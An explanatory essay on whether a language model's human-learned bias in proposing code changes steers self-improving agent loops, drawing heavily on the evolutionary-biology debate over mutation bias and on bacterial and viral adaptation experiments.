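# Does a human-trained model's bias in proposing variants steer where self-improvement goes?

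## What would it mean for a model's proposals to steer self-improvement?

In self-improvement, an AI system changes its own code, instructions or learned parameters and then keeps running with those changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from I. J. Good's 1966 writing on machines that design more capable successors to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real software of any substantial size, so present systems try a change and keep it if it seems to work.

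A large language model usually proposes the changes that a self-improving system tests. The model learned to program from code and text that people wrote, so it proposes human-looking changes far more often than others. An arrival bias is any systematic inequality in how often different variants appear for testing, regardless of their merit. A proposal bias is an arrival bias that comes from what a model learned in training. The question is whether proposal bias determines where self-improvement goes, or whether testing overrides it.

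### One change, followed through the loop

A self-improvement loop has three parts. The proposer generates candidate changes, the selection step decides which of them to keep, and a store holds the versions kept so far, from which the proposer starts again. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, put the selection step in one line: if A is the present agent and A′ the candidate, the next agent is A′ when the loop accepts the candidate and A when it doesn't. (An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act: prompts, memory, tools, and the logic that connects them. Engineers call that surrounding software the scaffold.)

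Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a loop in which a coding agent edits its own scaffold. The first version of the agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. The proposer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from 2024. It read logs of the agent's attempts at a coding benchmark, described a feature worth adding, and then added it to the agent's code. One addition let the agent view a chosen range of lines through a `view_range` parameter. A later one replaced the overwrite command with `str_replace`, which swaps one passage for another and returns an error if the old passage is missing or occurs more than once.

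Each new version then ran on ten coding tasks, mainly to check that it could still edit a codebase, and the versions that could ran on fifty more. The archive kept every working version, about half of those the loop produced, whether or not it scored better than its parent. Versions with high scores or few offspring so far were more likely to become the parent of the next change.

Other, stricter loops keep a candidate only if it beats the current version, so they discard most candidates. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), small models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters wrote the candidates. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of their rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. Selection therefore strongly affects the outcome in these loops, but it can only choose among the candidates the model proposes.

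### Why some changes arrive more often

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that training fitted largely to existing text. The probability of a whole edit is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An edit nobody has made usually contains several unlikely tokens, so the model is less likely to propose it than an edit made up of likely tokens, such as one that thousands of programmers have made in similar places.

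*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats a model's bias in proposing edits as an advantage. The older technique of genetic programming changes code at random. The paper's model learned from diffs, which are records of edits to files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and from the messages in which programmers explained those edits. Lehman and his co-authors planted up to five bugs in a short program and gave each method a single step to repair them all. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed as the number of bugs increased, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. The model, with 300 million parameters, could still repair all five. Without some bias toward sensible edits, very little worth keeping would reach the selection step.

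The same bias also narrows the range of proposals. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all now old, to start five software projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, which suits such work. On 525 smaller Python tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries, though thousands are in wide use. The models' recommendations in prose poorly predicted what they then used in code, so asking a model for its opinion can't replace counting its proposals.

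Newer models also favour particular tools. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a 2026 study by the company Amplifying, gave Claude Fable 5 requests in 20 tool categories without naming any tool. The model chose GitHub Actions and Stripe every time in their respective categories. But for caching, feature flags and some other jobs, it tended to write a little code of its own instead of installing a known product. A proposal bias can evidently be strong without always favouring the most popular package.

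How much the narrowness matters depends on the proposer's support, meaning the set of variants it has a non-negligible chance of producing. An unlikely variant within the support will turn up if the loop runs long enough, but tests can't select a variant outside it because the proposer won't produce one. The Rust result (none in 4,000 answers, from eight models given a hundred tries at each of five projects) doesn't show whether Rust is outside the support or just unlikely.

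### The rival answers

We can compare two loops with the same starting agent, test and kind of store. One uses a language model to propose changes, while the other uses an imaginary proposer that offers every possible change equally often. How close do each loop's designs stay to human ones?

If the language model's bias steers self-improvement, its loop stays closer to human designs than the other loop does for as long as it runs. If the bias only delays unfamiliar changes, the good ones still pass the test once the model proposes them, and both loops eventually reach the same designs. There may also be no gap to explain. People developed their designs by trial and error under demands much like those in the tests, so selection alone might produce human-like designs, whatever proposes them.

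An analogy from the evolutionary biologist Arlin Stoltzfus shows how steering and delay could each be right in different places. *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018) describes a blind robotic climber that reaches for a hold and then either shifts its weight onto it or doesn't. It climbs because it accepts higher holds more readily. If the limbs on its left side are longer, it spirals up to the left on a smooth dome but still reaches the only summit. On a rugged mountain, it tends to get stuck on a local peak up and to the left of where it began. Part of the disagreement about AI is therefore about whether good agent designs form one hill or many.

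The answer that biased proposals only delay a change applies to loops that run as long as they need to, but real loops stop. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs for 80 proposals. A change with a one-in-a-thousand chance per proposal has about an 8% chance of appearing at all in 80. If the delay outlasts the run, the final agent looks just as it would if the bias had steered it.

The new file editor shows why a single outcome is weak evidence that a proposer's bias steered self-improvement. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documentation describes an editor first released in October 2024 alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its parameters `view_range`, `old_str` and `new_str` and its command `str_replace` have the same names that the proposer in the Darwin Gödel Machine later used. It looks as if the model reproduced a tool it already knew. But replacing an exact string is also a good way for a language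 model to edit a file, so a decent test might have favoured it from any proposer. The names are harder to explain that way, since they can have done little for the score. However, the agent's human-written first version already had editor commands named `view` and `create`, as in Anthropic's tool, so some of the similarity was there from the start.

Distinguishing between the answers requires an experiment that varies one part of the loop and holds the others fixed. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) removes selection, on the grounds that while selection is running, nobody can tell whether programs converge because of the test or because of the model.

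Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, kept the test the same and changed the proposer's disposition. Claude Opus 5 improved programs for six tasks, in ten runs of fifteen sessions for each condition. The conditions differed only in a short statement of values in the model's instructions. The "openness" statement asked for bold transformations over safe tweaks, and the "conservation" statement asked for the opposite. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness run ended with either free-cell or graph-cut search, while every conservation run kept to an older column-based search and scored lower than every openness run. Across the tasks, programs written under different values started out alike and diverged over the sessions.

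That is decent evidence that a proposer's leanings can change what a loop builds when the scoring stays the same. It is weaker evidence for steering. Fifteen sessions is short, and the conservation runs might eventually have reached graph cuts. The values also guided which changes the agent committed, so they affected selection as well as proposals. And all the dispositions belonged to one human-trained model, so there was no comparison with a proposer of a different origin. The effect also depends on how much freedom the task gives the agent. When the experimenters fixed the search engine for the game 2048 and let the agent only tune it, the spread between value statements fell from 1.81 standard deviations to 0.70.

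### Frozen and retrained proposers

Ren and colleagues represent an agent as a pair made up of the model's weights θ, which are the numbers adjusted in training, and the scaffold Σ. A self-improvement loop can change only Σ, which is quick and fairly easy to undo, or it can update θ, which takes more resources and alters the model's behaviour across many tasks at once.

A frozen proposer keeps the same weights throughout the loop, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its proposals can still change, because the scaffold determines what the model reads before it writes, and an agent with better memory or tools will give it different things to read. A retrained proposer has its weights updated on the variants that selection kept, an idea Lehman and colleagues proposed in 2022. Retraining can change the bias itself, because it makes the model more likely to propose designs like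 those that survived, whether they were familiar or strange.

A self-improvement loop can change weights without retraining the proposer. For example, a frozen model could write the training code for another model, which would leave the source of the loop's bias, the frozen model itself, unchanged.

Changing an agent differs from changing a program that the agent writes, because a better coding agent writes its own successor, unlike a better polygon-drawing program. Zhou and colleagues reserve "self-evolving" for loops that retain a change in the agent and improve its later work. By that standard, much of the evidence on proposal bias, including the experiment with value statements, comes from loops that don't qualify as self-improvement, because they mainly improve a program for some task. Both kinds of loop are still informative, since both have a proposer and a test.

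### How human is a design?

A human-like design is one close to what human engineers have published or would recognise as standard practice. An argument about drift needs a way to measure that closeness. One way is to count how many of a program's techniques appear in the published literature. Another is to compute the program's distance from code that people wrote for the same job, by structure, size or choice of libraries. A third is to ask engineers how easily they could read and maintain the code.

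These measures can disagree. NumPy, a library for numerical work, is very standard in Python code, so using it counts as human-like by the first measure. But Twist and colleagues found that the models used NumPy on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't, which took their code further from the reference. A program could also use conventional techniques and still seem alien to the engineer who has to maintain it. Graph cuts are a textbook method, but the openness programs that Liang and colleagues collected were longer and more complex on average than those from a control without values. On the polygon task, they also got lower average ratings for maintainability than the conservation programs did, though the ratings overlapped.

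The choice of judge also matters. In that study, language models classified the algorithms and gave the maintainability ratings, and a model with habits learned from humans may find those same habits readable. The date of the comparison matters too, because engineers adopt designs that AI systems come up with. If "published practice" is continually updated to include those designs, the systems will appear never to have departed from it. Fixing the comparison at the date when the proposer's training data ends avoids this.

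### Mutation, selection and fixation

Biologists faced the question first because evolution also acts on variants that don't arise equally often. A mutation is a change in DNA that begins in a single individual. Selection makes variants more common when they help their carriers survive and reproduce. Fixation is the spread of a variant until the whole population carries it. A mutation corresponds roughly to a proposal, and fixation to a new version replacing the old one. The match is loose for a loop with an archive, because old versions remain available as parents and no variant has to become fixed.

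Some kinds of mutation happen much more often than others, which biologists call mutation bias. In developmental bias, the way an organism grows makes some forms more likely than others. By 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher was already arguing that mutation is too weak to direct evolution against selection, but Stoltzfus and others now dispute this. Many populations have adapted independently to the same challenge, in laboratories and in the wild, so biologists can use DNA sequences to count how often each mutation was involved.

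## Can a bias in new variants direct adaptation when selection is strong?

Fisher's case against mutation rested on a short calculation, which J. B. S. Haldane, another founder of mathematical genetics, worked out in the same period. Suppose almost every individual in a population carries the same version of a gene. Each generation, mutation turns it into a second version in one individual per million, and carriers of the second version leave 1% fewer offspring. Mutation raises the second version's frequency by about u per generation, where u is the mutation rate. Selection lowers it by about s × f, where s is the disadvantage and f is the second version's current frequency. The two effects cancel when f = u/s. Here that is 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, so the second version stays at about one individual in 10,000.

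Mutation changes a population slowly even when selection doesn't oppose it. At a rate of one conversion per million per generation, it would take about 690,000 generations to change half the population.

In 1930, Fisher used this to argue against orthogenesis, the idea that lineages evolve in directions set by their own internal tendencies. Stoltzfus quotes him as saying that theories granting such mechanisms "a power of directing the course of evolution" had to be rejected. The argument needed no experiments, since everyone agreed that mutation rates were small. Julian Huxley, George Gaylord Simpson and Ernst Mayr repeated it, and Stephen Jay Gould still relied on it in 2002.

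The calculation is correct, but it only determines whether mutation can make a harmful variant common while selection keeps removing it. It doesn't apply to a population in which selection favours two variants and one of them arises much more often than the other.

### Mutation as the source of new variants

Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus studied that second case in 2001. Mutation slightly shifts the frequencies of existing variants, which is the effect Fisher and Haldane measured, but it also creates new variants. In a population of N individuals, a new mutation moves a variant's frequency from zero to 1/N. Selection can't do that, however strong it is, because it only multiplies the numbers of variants already present. So a helpful variant that arises often may spread through the population before a better one appears.

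The mathematics takes two steps. Suppose each of N individuals carries one copy of a gene, and the gene mutates to a particular new variant at a rate μ per generation. On average, Nμ new copies of the variant then appear each generation. Most of them soon vanish by accident, since even a well-adapted individual may leave no offspring. Let π be the probability that a single new copy escapes that fate and reaches fixation. The rate at which the population changes to the new variant is the rate of arrival times the chance of success:

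R = Nμπ

Geneticists call this an origin-fixation model. It assumes that new variants are rare enough for each to be fixed or lost before the next one arrives. Now let a population that carries variant i have two possible next steps, to j or to k. The odds of one over the other are

R_ij / R_ik = (μ_ij / μ_ik) × (π_ij / π_ik)

Population size multiplies both rates, so it cancels, leaving the ratio of mutation rates times the ratio of fixation probabilities. Doubling how often a variant arises therefore raises its odds as much as doubling its chance of spreading.

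Haldane derived the usual estimate of π in 1927. Suppose each carrier leaves a random number of offspring that averages 1 + s, where s is now an advantage. The mutation disappears only if the lines descending from all those offspring disappear. With the standard Poisson distribution of offspring numbers, this gives 1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π), and for small s, π is close to 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of fixation.

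Suppose two helpful variants can arise in a population of 1,000. Variant A arises in one individual per 100,000 each generation and has a 1% advantage. Variant B arises a tenth as often but has a 2% advantage.

Variant A appears about once in 100 generations and succeeds 2% of the time, so a successful copy turns up about once in 5,000 generations. Variant B appears about once in 1,000 generations and succeeds 4% of the time, so a successful copy turns up about once in 25,000. A therefore wins five times as often as B, even though B is the better variant and selection favours both.

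Stoltzfus simulated this model with mutation rates that differed by up to a thousandfold, always giving the rarer variant twice the advantage. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the results closely followed the formula. He then varied the strength of selection, with the better variant's advantage ranging from 0.1% to 20%, and the odds between the two outcomes stayed about the same. Lowering the mutation rates brought the results closer to the formula. These findings don't fit the view that mutation and selection are opposing forces, which predicts that stronger selection would overcome the bias and weaker mutation would reduce it.

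Very strong selection can make a mutation bias matter more, because a variant's probability of fixation (its chance of spreading through the whole population) can't exceed 1. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* that selective advantages of 30% and 90% give fixation probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.83. A threefold difference in advantage therefore produces less than a twofold difference in the probability of fixation, while a tenfold difference in mutation rate still produces a tenfold difference in how often the variants arise.

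### When the better variant is already there

Strong selection alone, then, doesn't remove the effect of a mutation bias, but competition between variants can. Stoltzfus compares two kinds of restaurant. At a sushi conveyor, a diner accepts or refuses each dish as it passes. If five salmon dishes go by for every tuna dish, someone who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a diner who prefers cherry takes a slice of cherry. When he started his simulated populations with both variants already present at only 0.5%, mutation bias had essentially no effect on which one won.

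This is because a difference in advantage compounds while the variants compete. In the example above, when both variants are present, B's numbers grow about 1% faster than A's each generation. Over 1,000 generations, the ratio of B to A increases about 19,000-fold. Even if A started ten times as common, B would catch up in about 230 generations. In the origin-fixation model, by contrast, having twice A's advantage only makes B twice as likely as A to escape accidental loss.

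A large population can reach the same condition without any variation at the start. If the example has a million individuals instead of a thousand, A arises ten times per generation and B once, so lasting lines of both soon exist. A is ahead at first, but B catches up after roughly 300 generations, when each makes up only about 2% of the population, and then outcompetes A. Geneticists call this clonal interference. In organisms that don't exchange genes, lines with different helpful mutations compete, and a better mutation that arises later can stop an earlier one from reaching fixation.

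A large enough bias would still decide the outcome in that population. If A arose a thousand times as often as B, a lasting line of B would appear only about once in 2,500 generations, and A would usually have taken over by then. Population size therefore matters mainly because it affects the mutation supply, Nμ, and especially how long the population waits for the rarer variant.

In *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022) measured the decline in a more realistic model. They simulated a gene of 500 codons, the three-letter units of DNA that each specify one amino acid in a protein. A set fraction of the possible amino-acid changes were helpful, with an average advantage of 3%, and the rest were harmful. Each run started with identical copies of the gene and ended when one sequence had taken over. The researchers then recorded the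 helpful mutations in that sequence. They produced 50 datasets of a thousand runs each for every combination of population size, mutation rate and fraction of helpful changes.

They summarised the influence of mutation in one number, β. In their model, the expected number of adaptive changes from a given codon to a given amino acid is proportional to f × μ^β, where f is how common the codon is and μ is the rate of that mutation. Suppose one change arises ten times as often as another from equally common codons. If β is 1, the more frequent change contributes to adaptation ten times as often. If β is 0.5, it contributes about three times as often, and if β is 0, the mutation rate makes no difference.

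In the simulations, β was about 1 when the mutation supply was about 10⁻⁴. It fell toward 0 as the supply rose, with most of the fall between 10⁻² and 1. The effect therefore extends well beyond the conditions that the origin-fixation model assumes, but it weakens and eventually disappears as the supply increases.

When β is 1, mutation rates have their full proportional influence, but selection can still account for most of the pattern of changes. Cano and colleagues also tested how well mutation rates predicted which changes would turn up. At low and intermediate mutation supply, the predictions were best when many different changes were helpful and worst when few were. Changing the rate of one kind of DNA mutation alters the rates of around 60 kinds of amino-acid change. If only a handful of those changes help, which ones they are matters more than how often that whole class of mutations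 occurs.

A high supply of mutations also does less to weaken a bias's influence when the bias favours a class of mutations with very many members. Cano and colleagues note in their 2023 review that in an infinite-sites model, where no mutation occurs twice, bias stays influential whatever the supply. If two classes of mutation have the same spread of advantages, and one supplies ten times as many competing mutations as the other, it will supply the best one about ten times as often, however many compete. High supply removes a bias's influence only when it is high enough to bring in every important variant.

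In 2020, Gomez and colleagues modeled two traits adapting at the same time in very large asexual populations. One trait has a higher rate of helpful mutation, U, and the other has mutations with a larger advantage, s. Whichever trait would adapt faster by itself dominates, and the other stalls. In the origin-fixation regime, where mutations spread one at a time, the speed of adaptation is twice as sensitive to s as to U, because s affects both a mutation's chance of spreading and its benefit once it has spread. When many mutations compete, the trait with the higher U dominates only if the difference in U is at least ten to twelve times larger than the difference in s.

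That condition is much harder to meet, but Gomez and colleagues found that some reported cases of mutation-biased adaptation do. A less expected result of their model is that when U is larger than s, the speed of adaptation is again only twice as sensitive to s as to U, even though competition between mutations is pervasive.

### Svensson's objections

The evolutionary ecologist Erik Svensson is the most persistent critic of these claims. In *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution*, Svensson and Berger (2019) found little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptation. They accepted that it can interact with selection in small populations with little standing variation (variation present before selection begins to act on it), but argued that standard theory already covers this. They added that selection can shape the effects mutations have on an organism, which may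 give the false impression that mutations are steering adaptation.

Their article also contains the ratio equation. In *Reactionary fringe meets mutation-biased adaptation. 5. Beyond the "Synthesis" debate*, a 2019 blog post, Stoltzfus complains that the article derives the 2001 result in four steps and credits Fisher, Haldane and Motoo Kimura, none of whom made that argument. The two sides agree on the equation but disagree about how often real populations meet its conditions.

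Svensson set out those conditions at more length in a 2022 commentary, arguing that mutation bias would matter only if populations are small, mutation rates are high, selection is weak, standing variation is limited, or helpful mutations interfere with each other's effects. Wild populations usually have abundant standing variation and low mutation rates, and selection on them is often strong. Svensson concluded that the conditions for mutation bias to play a major role are restrictive, though not impossible to meet.

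Another question in the commentary is what a mutation bias would direct. Many traits, such as body size, depend on small contributions from many genes. Suppose ten genes each have one version that increases size and one that decreases it, and the best size is in the middle. Any of the 252 combinations of five increasing and five decreasing versions produces that size. Mutation could influence which combination a population ends up with, while selection determines the size.

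*Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, by Cano, Couce, Stoltzfus and three other researchers, replies to the commentary and lists six of its conditions as unwarranted: small populations, weak selection, high mutation rates, strict origin-fixation conditions, genetic drift and reciprocal sign epistasis. Genetic drift is random change in how common variants are. In reciprocal sign epistasis, whether each of two mutations helps or harms depends on whether the other is present, so two mutations that are useful separately can be harmful together.

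They point out that the first four are absent from the 2001 model, which showed an effect well outside the origin-fixation regime. The supposed need for drift came from a different model, in which slightly harmful mutations become fixed by chance. A model of a single adaptive step needs no assumption about epistasis, the way mutations interact, and in the 2022 simulations the mutations' effects were additive.

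Cano and colleagues also object to how Svensson frames the question in writing that "mutation bias is unlikely to overpower selection". They argue that mutation draws from all possible variants while selection draws only from those that exist, so mutation bias does not overpower selection when A spreads before B exists.

They also point to an inconsistency in Svensson's position. Svensson accepts models of speciation in which two populations diverge because the same helpful mutations happen to arise in a different order in each. If a chance difference in order can affect evolution, a predictable difference in arrival must be able to affect it too.

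### Which objections hold up

The reply is right that the effect requires neither weak selection nor a high mutation rate. Stoltzfus's simulations showed the same bias across a 200-fold range of selection strengths, and the bias followed the formula most closely when mutations were rare. The reply is also right that the effect does not depend on drift. Chance eliminates most new mutations even in large populations, and the ones that spread in these models do so because they are beneficial. Calling mutation bias an "independent force" is also wrong, because in the theory every variant that takes over does so through selection.

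The objection about population size is partly right, because a bias has less influence as the mutation supply rises. In Cano and colleagues' own simulations, that influence falls to zero. But the population doesn't have to be small, since a large one may still wait a long time for a particular rare mutation. *Mutation-biased adaptation is consequential even in large bacterial populations*, a 2025 preprint that combines simulations with experiments on *Escherichia coli*, makes this claim in its title. The reply is correct that the effect doesn't require strict origin-fixation conditions, though it reaches its full, proportional size only under conditions close to them.

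Mutation bias has a lasting effect only if there is epistasis between A and B, so that the spread of A makes B less useful or unnecessary. If B is still just as useful after A spreads, B will eventually arise and spread too, and the bias will have changed only the order. Stoltzfus quotes a 1971 example in which Jack King imagined a protein that would improve with either serine or methionine at the same position. Serine has six codons and methionine has one, so serine is roughly six times as likely to become fixed, and after that a change to methionine may no longer help.

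King's example works even if serine and methionine are not harmful together, so Svensson's condition is stricter than necessary. A lasting difference still requires some interaction of this kind. Cano and colleagues accept in their 2023 review that without epistasis, when the set of possibilities is fixed and finite, bias changes the path adaptation takes but not where it ends.

Svensson's example of the ten genes is also still valid, within limits. Cano and colleagues fairly reply that it shows different genes producing the same trait but isn't a model of mutation bias, because nothing in it makes some mutational changes more likely than others. But they also note that in existing models where selection holds a single trait near an optimum, a mutation bias toward larger or smaller values shifts the trait only slightly. So showing that mutation influenced which DNA changes occurred doesn't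 show that it influenced the organism's traits.

Standing variation is the strongest objection, and it isn't among the six conditions that the reply calls unwarranted, although the reply quotes the passages in which Svensson mentions it. Cano and colleagues agree with the classical view for populations that adapt only by shifting the frequencies of existing variants. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, a 2023 review, makes the same distinction. Adaptive variants that already exist compete, and the fittest may win, but mutation bias can decide the result when one new mutation takes over before a rival appears.

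The evidence for a proportional influence comes from the second kind of population. Cano and colleagues estimated β values close to 1 for yeast and two bacteria, but those populations had little initial diversity, and the bacterium studied outside the laboratory exchanged few genes, if any. Cano and colleagues say it remains open whether mutation bias matters as much in sexual populations, where recombination also brings together mutations that arose in different individuals. In *Constructive neutral evolution* (2012), Stoltzfus had already warned against overestimating the reach of these models, describing the clean separation of origin and fixation as an idealisation that applies strictly only in imaginary cases.

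Abundant variation isn't enough to remove a mutation bias. The variants that would solve the new problem have to be present in enough copies to survive accidental loss, and that requirement can be hard to meet. Suppose A and B both carried a 1% disadvantage before the environment changed, with A arising in one individual per 100,000 and B in one per million. By Fisher and Haldane's formula, f = u/s, A would have a frequency of 10⁻³ and B a frequency of 10⁻⁴, so the standing variation would have the same tenfold bias as the mutations that produced it.

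In a population of 10,000, that means about ten copies of A and a single copy of B, which may well be lost before spreading. In a population of 100 million, it means 100,000 copies of A and 10,000 of B, so both are safe from accidental loss and the better variant outcompetes the other.

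## Do organisms adapt through the mutations that arise most often?

The most direct test is to change which mutations arise, keep selection the same, and see whether populations adapt differently. Bacteria suit this test well because a researcher can start hundreds of populations from nearly identical cells, with almost no existing genetic variation.

### Experiments that change the mutations

DNA has four letters: A, G, C and T. A transition is a mutation that swaps A with G or C with T, and a transversion is any other swap. Each letter has one possible transition and two possible transversions, but in most species transitions happen two to four times as often as that 1:2 ratio implies.

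In *Bypass of genetic constraints during mutator evolution to antibiotic resistance*, Couce, Rodríguez-Rojas and Blázquez (2015) grew 576 populations of *Escherichia coli* in doubling concentrations of the antibiotic cefotaxime. They used an ordinary strain and two mutators, strains whose faulty DNA repair makes certain mutations much more common. The *mutH* mutator produces extra transitions, and the *mutT* mutator produces extra transversions from A to C.

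The mutators' adaptive mutations reflected their different biases. Cano and colleagues' 2023 review plots the changes in *ftsI*, the gene for the protein that cefotaxime attacks. Among resistant populations, *mutH* strains tended to have transitions there, while *mutT* strains tended to have A-to-C transversions. Mutators also mutate more often overall, so the ordinary strain isn't a perfect control, but that matters less when comparing the two mutators.

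The two mutators still ended up about equally resistant. All the bacteria carried TEM-1, an enzyme that breaks down some antibiotics related to cefotaxime. A few known mutations can adapt it to cefotaxime itself. In one mutator, none of the useful first mutations in that enzyme arose more often than normal, so it seemed likely to do worse. It adapted instead through mutations in the drug's target, and both mutators evolved more than 1,000-fold resistance. The bias changed which mutations produced the resistance but had little effect on how resistant the bacteria became, as one would expect from Svensson's example of interchangeable genes.

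Horton, Flanagan and colleagues (2021), in *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built*, altered the mutation rate at a single position. They used two strains of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that couldn't swim because they lacked a working master gene for building flagella. Each population started in the middle of a plate of soft agar. When a mutant regained the ability to swim, it spread outward, and the researchers sampled the leading edge within a day.

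In the first strain, 23 of 24 populations regained movement through the same mutation, a change from A to C at position 289 of the gene *ntrB*. The protein this gene encodes is about 96% identical in the second strain, but none of that strain's 22 populations regained movement through that mutation. Near position 289, the two strains' genes differ at six silent positions, where a change of letter leaves the protein unchanged. Horton and colleagues gave each strain the other's six letters. The mutation then appeared in none of 8 populations of the first strain and in 8 of 10 populations of the second.

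They also tested whether the mutation was better than the alternatives. When they introduced it into the altered first strain, the bacteria swam about as well as other mutants. In the original strain, they competed bacteria carrying the mutation against two other *ntrB* mutants. Starting from equal numbers, the bacteria with the mutation led in 4 of 15 competitions, while the other two mutants led in 8 and 3. When they were added three hours after the others, they never led. The mutation had evidently dominated the main experiment because it usually arose first.

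Horton and colleagues suspect that the six silent letters help a DNA strand fold into a hairpin that leaves position 289 exposed, though they haven't confirmed this. The bias is very local. One of the competing mutants also had an A-to-C change in *ntrB*, at position 683, but that change turned up in only one of 116 populations of the first strain and a close relative.

Because these experiments changed the mutation process, they are the best evidence that a mutation bias can cause adaptation to take a different genetic route. But the biases were extreme, as few organisms in nature have a broken repair system or a hotspot this strong. The swimming experiment also favoured whichever mutant swam out first.

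### Experiments that measure both mutation rate and fitness

Ordinary mutation rates vary less. To test whether these smaller differences still affect adaptation, researchers can let many identical populations adapt, then measure how often each successful mutation arises and how much it helps.

MacLean, Perron and Gardner (2010), in *Diminishing returns from beneficial mutations and pervasive epistasis shape the fitness landscape*, exposed populations of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to the antibiotic rifampicin and isolated the first helpful mutation to take over in each. Cano and colleagues later reanalysed the results from 284 cultures, which had produced 35 resistance mutations in one gene. MacLean's group had measured the mutation rates of 11 of these, and the highest was 30 times the lowest. The mutations' advantages ranged from 30% to 90%, so their chances of taking over once they arose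 differed by less than a factor of two.

If adaptation happens one new mutation at a time, the thirtyfold range in mutation rates should affect the outcome much more than the twofold range in their chances of fixation. The results fit that prediction. The two most common mutations were in the middle of the fitness range, and a mutation's frequency was roughly proportional to its rate. Rate and fitness advantage weren't correlated, so higher fitness doesn't explain why mutations with higher rates were more common. The main weakness is that the comparison covers only 11 mutations and leaves out the 24 whose rates nobody measured.

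Viruses that infect bacteria give similar results. In a 2005 experiment described by Cano and colleagues, researchers followed 20 populations of the virus ΦX174 through a single adaptive step. The most common mutation spread through six of the populations, although it was only the fourth fittest. A model with unequal mutation rates, which the researchers had estimated from other data, predicted the outcomes better than a model that assumed equal rates.

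*Mutation-Driven Parallel Evolution during Viral Adaptation* (Sackman, McGee and colleagues, 2017) compared four viruses in this way, with 20 populations of each. The most common mutation was not the fittest in any of the four. Of the 80 changes, 74 were transitions and 6 were transversions. A 1:2 ratio would give about 27 transitions and 53 transversions.

A ratio of 74 to 6 is far more lopsided than the usual mutation bias, so it probably reflects more than that bias. The same mutations recurred in several populations, so the 80 changes aren't independent, and a few useful mutations that happened to be transitions could have added a lot to the total. The most common mutation was never the fittest, which is harder to explain without unequal mutation rates or a lot of luck.

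### Evidence from adaptation that has already happened

Outside the laboratory, biologists usually can't rerun adaptation or measure how each mutation affected fitness when it arose. But they can count the mutations that contributed to adaptation and compare the count with what they would expect if mutation rates made no difference.

Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, collected protein changes that had arisen independently at least twice and that other evidence linked to a benefit. Their ten natural cases include insects that can eat milkweed toxins, birds that live at high altitude and weeds that survive herbicides. In total, 55 different changes arose 231 times, through 132 transitions and 99 transversions. A 1:2 ratio of transitions to transversions would give 77 and 154. Counting each change once gives 28 transitions and 27 transversions,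 while the same ratio would give about 18 and 37.

The excess of transitions doesn't depend on one case. HIV's resistance to the drug ritonavir supplied 41 of the transitions and only 4 of the transversions, but the remaining cases still have 91 transitions and 95 transversions. Nine of the ten cases have more transitions than the 1:2 ratio expected without mutation bias. The exception is herbicide resistance in grasses, with 7 transitions and 18 transversions. The size of the excess is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the ratio of transitions to transversions runs from 0.66 to 2.6, compared with the expected 0.5.

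Counting only changes that arose at least twice probably makes the effect look larger than it is in adaptation generally, because a mutation that arises often is more likely to turn up twice. Mistaking neutral changes for adaptive ones could also inflate the effect, because neutral changes follow mutation rates closely. Stoltzfus and McCandlish calculate that to produce the excess, about a quarter of the natural changes would have to be misidentified, and all of those would have to be transitions. They consider this unlikely because each change has specific evidence behind it, usually experimental.

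The excess of transitions was larger in laboratory adaptation, with 304 transitions and 85 transversions in five sets of experiments. It's unclear whether this difference comes from the laboratory conditions or the kind of organism, because all the laboratory cases involve bacteria and their viruses, while most of the natural ones involve animals, plants and fungi.

A more serious alternative explanation is that transitions are more useful than transversions. Laboratory measurements show little difference between them overall, but Stoltzfus and McCandlish concede that these measurements can't detect differences between the two types among the rare mutations that help most.

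Tuberculosis provides a better test. Payne, Menardo and colleagues (2019), in *Transition bias influences the evolution of antibiotic resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, studied two partly overlapping collections of mutations known to make the bacterium drug-resistant. In the first, resistance had evolved through 1,755 transitions and 1,020 transversions, a ratio of about 1.7. In the second, it had evolved through 1,771 transitions and 900 transversions, a ratio of about 2.0. Across all the mutations in the first collection's 9,351 genomes, whether or not they affected resistance, the ratio was 1.9.

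Payne and colleagues then compared different mutations that produce the same protein. The DNA triplet ATG codes for the amino acid methionine, and changing its last letter to A, C or T always gives isoleucine. Only the change to A is a transition, so without mutation bias there should be half as many transitions as transversions. But one collection had 88 transitions and 49 transversions, and the other had 96 and 39. Since the resulting proteins are identical, selection on the protein can't account for the excess. Payne and colleagues also found a transition bias in DNA that doesn't code for protein.

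Selection could still outweigh the bias toward transitions when few good resistance mutations were available. Among the drugs with enough data to test, only isoniazid showed no transition bias, and resistance to it depended mostly on a single transversion in the gene *katG*.

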